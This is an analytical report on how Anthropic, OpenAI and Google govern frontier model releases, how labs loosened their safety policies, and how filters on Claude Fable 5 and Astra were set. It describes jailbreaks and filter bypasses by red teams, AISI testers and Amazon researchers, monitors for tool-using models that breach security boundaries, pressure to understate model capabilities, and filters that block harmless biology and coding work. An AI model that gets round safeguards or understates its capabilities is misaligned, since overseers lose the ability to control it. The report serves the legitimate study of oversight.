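| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research | Ambitious security projects, monitoring of all critical AI development, and tougher tests of its models and safeguards |
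| OpenAI (Critical) | An AI researcher better than any human, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google (two levels) | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates, or a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | A safety case, with stronger protection against theft at the second level |

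If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would probably count its threshold as crossed, but OpenAI would do so only if the model also met its test for a superhuman researcher. OpenAI's response is stricter as written, however, so neither policy is more cautious in every respect.

The way a lab measures progress matters too. If AI doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, the overall pace would be unchanged, and Anthropic would not count the doubling test as met. It argues that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but the models would already be doing a great deal of the research.

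Labs can also leave a margin by acting before the evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and EU rules, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It did this with its Astra model in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google sets "alert thresholds" intended to warn it before a model reaches a critical level.

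### Anthropic: two signatures, sometimes more

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether development or release can go ahead. They also decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The assessment appears in the Risk Report, Anthropic's main safety document, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft, colleagues look for weaknesses, and trusted outsiders usually comment as well. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the officer.

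Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic needs their approval only when a marginal risk argument plays a major role, meaning that the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already create.

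Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who decides whether a marginal risk argument plays a "major" role. The officer may make that second decision, since they make the judgement calls on interpreting the policy. They would then be deciding whether they and the chief executive lose the final say.

There is also a gap between Risk Reports, when Anthropic may release several models. It must publish a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But the rule involving the board and the Trust refers only to approval of a Risk Report, so it is unclear whether they would have to approve a model released between reports on the basis of a marginal risk argument.

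Outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, Anthropic said in November 2026 that its current models had not crossed that threshold but that future ones might soon.

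The Trust can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Neither a reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and can publish their criticisms, as long as they leave out confidential details.

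These are good rules for independence, but the review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore appear 37 days after the board received a report that the two executives had already approved. Anthropic hopes that outside reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust conduct their own reviews.

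Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch errors, but it can hardly count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

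Anthropic can stop without any of these checks. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, but commits it to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and Anthropic's policy relies mostly on the company being willing.

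### OpenAI: advisers without a veto

Before OpenAI releases a model that might reach a new level, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached that level, or it can ask for deeper testing, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

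If the model has reached a level, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership also appoints the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group, and the members serve one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

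OpenAI's board has more explicit power than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's board could presumably replace a chief executive whose decisions it opposed, but that is a much more drastic step than reversing one release. Still, OpenAI can release a model without its board's approval, so the board has to intervene if it wants to stop one.

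The group mainly has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers how capable the model is, how someone could misuse it, how well the safeguards performed in tests, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. The word "sufficiently" means OpenAI can stop reducing the risk before it is as small as possible. The framework doesn't define that stopping point, so two careful groups could weigh the same evidence and disagree.

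OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards were. The halt therefore lasts only until OpenAI writes a standard and considers it met, and its leadership has the final say on changes to the framework. This became a practical issue in September 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, in cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the assessment).

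In August 2026, OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September it added that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It was still working on a framework to put this into practice, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

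One of OpenAI's newer procedures gives less senior staff more power to stop work than the framework gives the advisory group. Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under the framework, leadership can release a model despite its advisers' doubts. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

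It is less clear who will do the testing in future. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The framework leaves outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion, but in November the company began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings.

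### Google and the other labs

Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release and brings in internal and outside experts as needed. If the model reaches a tracked or critical level, staff develop safeguards and assess the residual risk. At a critical level, they also prepare a safety case. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable.

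Google doesn't identify this body or disclose who sits on it, who appoints them, or whether the chief executive can overrule them. The framework's three-sentence section on governance describes the structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with a way to escalate concerns. Outsiders can't tell whether the body is stricter than its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI.

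The same body can exempt a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, from the full capability assessment. For misuse risks, Google requires this body's approval only before external release. For models that could evade oversight or accelerate AI research, Google also requires approval for high-risk internal uses. This is sensible because such a model could do damage before any customer had access to it.

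Three other developers took somewhat different approaches in the policies they published in 2025. Meta committed to stopping development if a model could uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Microsoft gave the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who had to consider whether a model's benefits outweighed its residual risk. Elon Musk's xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects. An outsider with the right test questions could check whether a model meets that limit, but the result wouldn't show how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe.

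The table compares the three main policies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Does anyone have a veto? | Board and Trust, only when a marginal risk argument plays a major role | Board can reverse decisions; the advisory group can't block them | The unnamed body can refuse; Google doesn't disclose who could overrule it |
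| Is there an outside reviewer? | Required for heavily redacted reports on models past the automated-research threshold; the Trust can request one at other times | At OpenAI's discretion, plus the pilot with four outside groups | Where Google considers it appropriate |
| What must the lab publish? | Risk Reports every three to six months, noting any redactions | Test results and reasoning for major releases, possibly redacted or summarised | Google aims to tell governments about unmitigated, material risks to public safety |
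| Who can change the policy? | Chief executive and officer propose; board approves after consulting the Trust | Advisory group recommends; leadership decides; board can reverse | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |

### How likely may a catastrophe be?

None of the three main policies sets a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest, since the harms OpenAI must consider under it include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Britain's limit for large industrial accidents uses almost the same number of deaths, but it also caps the yearly probability of such an accident, which OpenAI's framework does not.

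Anthropic and Google also rely on words rather than numbers. In its August report, Anthropic claims that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions, is "low", and that severe and pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and aims to balance safety with innovation.

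The labs have a fair defence, since nobody has the accident records needed to calculate such a probability, and a precise figure could give false confidence. But even a rough estimate would make it easier to spot when a lab accepts more risk. If a lab accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk one year and a 1 in 100 risk the next, outsiders could ask why, but they might miss the change if the lab described both risks as "low".

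The lack of a limit matters more because the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have to judge whether a risk is acceptable, also answer for their company's revenue, which a delayed release can hurt immediately. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may be better placed to resist that pressure, but is still an employee.

One argument for letting the chief executive decide is that they can halt a project, move staff to safety work and take the blame if things go wrong. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and put its largest planned run on hold. That is evidence that executives will accept delays, although the companies' leaders supported both this pause and Anthropic's. A harder test would come if the safety advisers wanted to stop and the chief executive didn't. OpenAI records its advisory group's recommendations internally, and employees can ask for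 a summary, but the framework doesn't explicitly require the company to tell the public when leadership rejects a recommendation.

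## How have AI labs justified loosening their own rules?

A lab's leaders can also rewrite a safety policy that blocks what they want to do, although Anthropic's leaders need their board's approval. The labs publish the new versions and usually give reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an unusually full change log, which covers every version since September 2023.

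Labs have mostly justified loosening their rules by saying that the old margin was unnecessary, that the rule proved unworkable, or that keeping it would put them at too great a competitive disadvantage. The table sorts the main relaxations by the reason the lab gave.

| Date | Lab | Relaxation | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | No automatic increase in safeguards when a model can survive and copy itself | Unnecessary |
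| October 2024 | Anthropic | No fixed sixfold buffer between tests and danger levels | Unworkable |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests after six months of improvements instead of three | Unworkable |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk | Other policies cover it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Weaker safeguards allowed if a rival releases a dangerous system | Competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | No required protection against sophisticated insiders | Unnecessary |
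| February 2026 | Anthropic | No implied promise to pause; stronger security becomes an industry recommendation | Competition, and unworkable |

### Margins that seemed unnecessary

The best reason to relax a rule is good evidence that the danger is smaller than people thought, and British safety inspectors also accept this reason. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards as soon as a model could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing. It had wanted some threshold in place while it learned about the threats, and it no longer believed that such a model would need the stronger safeguards. The change log includes no test results to support this change of view.

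On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the safeguards it had designed for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Previously, the only attackers ASL-3 explicitly said Anthropic did not have to stop were highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

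Anthropic argued that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have access to an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated its filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. But a single thief could publish the model for everyone, so having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely without reducing the harm it could do.

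Holden Karnofsky, who led the next rewrite of Anthropic's policy, adds a more practical reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some colleagues had thought ASL-3 was supposed to stop even expert employees with authorised access, and Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. The protection may have been both unnecessary and unachievable, but Anthropic gave only the first reason in its change log.

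When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it planned to handle the problem through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse. Those measures work mostly after release, whereas the framework had required OpenAI to assess a model's persuasive abilities beforehand.

### Rules that proved unworkable

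Anthropic originally set a buffer so that a model that passed its tests would still be well short of the danger level. The buffer was sixfold in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in efficiency. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of testing was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it needed. Instead, its staff had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from the danger level and estimate informally how further development would change the test results.

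This is a good reason to doubt the number six, but a weak reason to have no number at all. Engineers never calculated the aircraft safety factor of 1.5 either, and they still use it. Uncertainty about where danger begins normally calls for a larger buffer. Outsiders can also challenge a fixed number more easily than a judgement that a model is "sufficiently far" from danger.

Anthropic had a better case for testing less often. It found that teams on the three-month schedule had to keep repeating tests when they could have been making them more thorough. One careful test may well reveal more than two hurried ones. But a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer, and Anthropic didn't publish a comparison showing that less frequent testing caught more.

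The threshold for automated research has been harder to define. Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds. The lower one was reached when a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and Anthropic then had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic later replaced both with a single threshold based on the higher one, and revised the definition in April and July because it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions may have made the definition clearer, but without the lower threshold, Anthropic no longer has to justify itself at that earlier point.

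### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's policy has always let it loosen its restrictions in response to reckless rivals, but the conditions for doing so have become much less strict. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces the change. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act. The change log doesn't include the looser condition in its list of notable changes for that version.

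In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause saying it may weaken its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google's reservation in its 2025 framework was broader. Whether Google adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

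In February 2026 Anthropic reversed the starting point. As Williams and Freund explain, it had previously begun with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic promises to delay a model past the automated-research threshold in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
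- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed their overall protection.

Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, or if it can't tell how careful its rivals are. That may be the most common situation, since Amodei says US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

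### The promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its first policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in February 2026.

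Anthropic also stopped promising security strong enough to keep a foreign state from stealing its most dangerous future models, and instead made that level of security a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards, so its current safety margin didn't shrink, but it gave up margin it had promised for later, more dangerous models.

Anthropic's explanations for loosening its policy differ in emphasis. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what all developers do. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited unclear test results, slow government action and requirements that one company might be unable to meet alone. It noted that the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Karnofsky emphasises flaws in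 the old policy more than competition.

One of those flaws was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed certain lines would require it to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. This is a serious problem, but any rule with consequences creates it. A restaurant that must close if it fails an inspection has a reason to hide violations, and the usual solution is to use an independent inspector rather than to stop closing restaurants that fail.

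The claim that Anthropic's old policy was unworkable depends on the argument about competition. Anthropic could have complied by pausing, possibly for years by Karnofsky's estimate, so the policy was unworkable only for a company that intended to keep up with its rivals. When an aircraft maker can't build a strong enough wing, the aircraft stays on the ground, and nobody concludes that the strength requirement is unworkable.

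Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the clause about competitors when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because it was honest, and they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause. They also noted that many people had believed the promise was binding and that Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

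Anthropic had other options that would not have meant a long pause. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have required its board to approve models above a certain capability, or promised minimum staffing for safety work.

Anthropic dropped some risks from its policy without giving a reason. The new policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons. It also left out cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had not made a formal category. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Seven months later, OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating for cybersecurity.

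### Does going ahead lower the total risk?

The case against pausing alone is a version of the marginal risk argument, and it makes three claims:

1. Other companies will build dangerous models anyway.
2. A company that pauses loses its influence over how safely they do so.
3. That influence prevents more harm than the company's own models add.

If all three are true, the company makes the world safer by going ahead, even with a model that is dangerous in absolute terms.

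The first claim is plausible but too simple. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, though he doesn't name them. But a pause could help even if rivals didn't stop, because they might slow down a little without a leader to chase. Some leading labs also say they don't want competition to set the pace. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a slowdown, and OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Such statements are easy to make, but OpenAI's two-week training pause that August suggests that at least one major rival will sometimes slow down.

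There is better evidence for the second claim. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and nine more companies have followed. The policy also pushed Anthropic to build better filters against weapons requests, which some other companies then imitated. But the policy gained this influence while it appeared to promise a pause. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now copy the retreat without adding Anthropic's new reporting.

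They also think a pause could be influential, because it would show that a company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Karnofsky replies that the evidence is often too ambiguous for that. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence might seem alarmist, and governments might take its next warning less seriously. Karnofsky doesn't rule out pausing to raise the alarm in future, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

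The third claim requires a comparison that nobody can make with confidence. Suppose rivals create a 10% risk of catastrophe and the company's own models would add one percentage point. Going ahead lowers the total risk only if the company's influence cuts the rivals' risk by more than a tenth. If its presence also speeds up the race and raises the rivals' risk to 10.5%, its influence must cut that risk by more than a seventh.

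Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices. Some critics think the acceleration matters more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that some of them argue it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Neither side has measured the two effects, and Anthropic, which is estimating them, earns more if it decides to go ahead.

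If one company can't solve the problem alone, it has a strong reason to seek laws that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic had done less to seek such laws than its own argument required. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for binding rules that would let the government block or reverse the release of unsafe models. That answers part of the criticism, but a draft bill from Anthropic later leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the bill was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

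### When every lab uses the argument

Suppose that 100 attackers are spread evenly across four labs. The weakest lab's safeguards stop 60% of attacks, and the other three labs' stop 96%. Ten attacks succeed at the weakest lab and one at each of the others, for a total of 13. The three more careful labs then cite the weakest one as a reason to relax their safeguards, which now stop only 64%. Nine attacks succeed at each of them, and the total rises to 37. All three could still truthfully say they are more protective than the weakest lab, as OpenAI's clause requires.

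OpenAI's clause also forbids a meaningful increase in overall risk, which ought to prevent this. But the size of the increase depends on what attackers do. If all 100 go to the weakest lab, 40 succeed whether or not the other labs relax their safeguards. A lab that assumes this can conclude that its own safeguards protect nobody. But if most attackers use whichever model they already have, relaxing those safeguards does a lot of harm. A lab that invokes the clause should therefore publish its evidence about how attackers choose between models and how its rival's safeguards compare with its own.

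Pausing raises a similar problem. If five labs each contribute a fifth of the risk, each can say that stopping alone would leave most of the risk in place, and all five carry on. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by carrying on. Karnofsky rejects the comparison because he expects some companies to treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But the temptation to take advantage of others' restraint is also part of the prisoner's dilemma. If those companies would exploit any pause, a voluntary agreement would be fragile, which strengthens the argument for a law.

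### What the labs tightened

Labs have also tightened some of their rules. The rewrite that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's clearly better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, though it wouldn't necessarily delay a model for this. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside reviews. Google added its tracked levels in the same month. It has also recommended stronger protection against theft for models that could speed up AI research.

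Anthropic now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of ambitious but non-binding goals. Karnofsky thinks achievable goals motivate staff better than standards nobody knows how to reach. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) provides some early support for this. The company wanted to be able, by January 2027, to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It declared the goal met in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

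Anthropic has narrowed one of its internal checks. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received its full Risk Reports. Now only a group of at least 200 employees must receive them, and other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason was that a growing company needs to protect its most sensitive information. That is sensible, but it means fewer employees can check the full evidence for problems.

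### Anthropic crosses the line and then slows down

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had judged, though it was uncertain, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. As Karnofsky understood the old policy, crossing the equivalent threshold would have required a pause or slowdown.

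This gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that companies assess their models more honestly when a finding doesn't force them to stop. But Anthropic may still have been late. METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's private data, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July had already crossed the threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

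On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, alongside its pause on general releases. It wanted time to improve the models' alignment and protect them better from theft. More than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models, began moving to safety and security work. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

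The delay shows that a leading lab can slow down a little without its rivals' agreement. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although one morning's trading is little evidence of the long-term cost. The delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic could have kept its old promise, because six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought a pause might last. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it will make that judgement itself.

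## How were the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Astra set and adjusted?

When a safety framework requires safeguards on a dangerous model, somebody has to decide how strict to make them. Anthropic and OpenAI faced that decision in 2026 with models that were exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with unusually strict filters, withdrew it three days later because of a government order, and loosened one of the filters in August. OpenAI delayed Astra's release for several weeks, until September.

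### Fable 5's strict filters

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that no existing safeguards were strong enough for a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports, it released a successor to the public. The successor came out on 9 June as two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone with extra filters, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing organisations without the filters on hacking.

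The filters are safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check for hacking. A detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. Anthropic combines the two results to decide whether to block.

A blocked request usually goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Most users who hit a false positive therefore get a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. Because that error does less harm, the threshold rule justifies a stricter filter. Developers who build products on Fable 5 get a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves.

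Anthropic later explained how it wants the hacking filter to treat four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Example | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's systems, with permission, to test its defences | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other available models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
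| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, though it will block some by mistake |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this its "safety margin". It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, partly to save time. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It later estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In effect, Anthropic released the model sooner and compensated by blocking more requests, much as NASA compensated for a smaller safety factor with flight restrictions.

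That choice affected biologists far more than most users. Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis saw them trigger on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. But at launch the biology filter blocked almost every biology question.

Two other filters also bear on Anthropic's commercial interests. One blocks attempts to train rival models on Fable 5's answers, and the other blocks some work on building frontier models. Anthropic worries that Fable 5 could speed up developers with weaker safeguards, which is a legitimate safety concern. But these filters' false positives mostly affect people who build competing models, so Anthropic has less reason to reduce them than it does in biology, where false positives frustrate its customers.

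### What Anthropic knew at launch

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on how the new model changed the company's risk assessment, but Anthropic didn't say in its launch announcement who set the filters' thresholds.

Anthropic did give a rough standard for the hacking filter, which it expected to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Red teams are specialists who try to break a system so its makers can improve it. This standard works as an informal risk acceptance criterion and allows for someone eventually getting through. Anthropic thinks a perfect defence is probably impossible.

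When nobody tried to disguise the attack, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a hacking benchmark. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could back up and try again whenever the filter stopped it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

Outsiders looked for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A public contest with about 100,000 attempts produced two, each limited to a single task. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most kinds of hacking help at once. But the contestants attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar filters, and they couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a blocked conversation.

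The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the final version of the filters and got further. Within a few hours, its testers could get answers to single hacking questions, and after about two more days they could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row. They hadn't reliably obtained all the steps of a long attack when Anthropic launched Fable 5, but they were still improving their method.

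The institute's result is the most informative of these because its test was independent and targeted the filters that customers would get. But the test was unfinished, and Anthropic released Fable 5 before learning whether its filters would survive several days of that attack.

Biology was a closer call. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. But the model rarely produced original ideas and often went along with flawed plans. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.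 Blocking most biology requests gave the company a margin in case that judgment was wrong.

### The government's order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order included Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

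The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code.

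This marginal risk argument is easier to test than most, because anyone with access to the models can repeat the comparison. If the results hold, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It is harder to rule out that a skilled attacker could have extended the technique to something worse.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It also argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That seems right if, as Anthropic says, every lab's safeguards have narrow gaps.

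Anthropic settled the matter with the government by training a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware also reported that the centre reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

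The new filter may have added little safety. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and the filter mainly hurt programmers whose harmless requests it now blocked. Anthropic published the 99% figure without saying how much false alarms had increased. If the government had good reason to think the technique enabled more than that, the added safety may have been worth the extra false alarms, but the government gave no such reason in its letter.

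According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic set the hacking filter on a later model, Claude Opus 5, to trigger less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic had deliberately left hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training.

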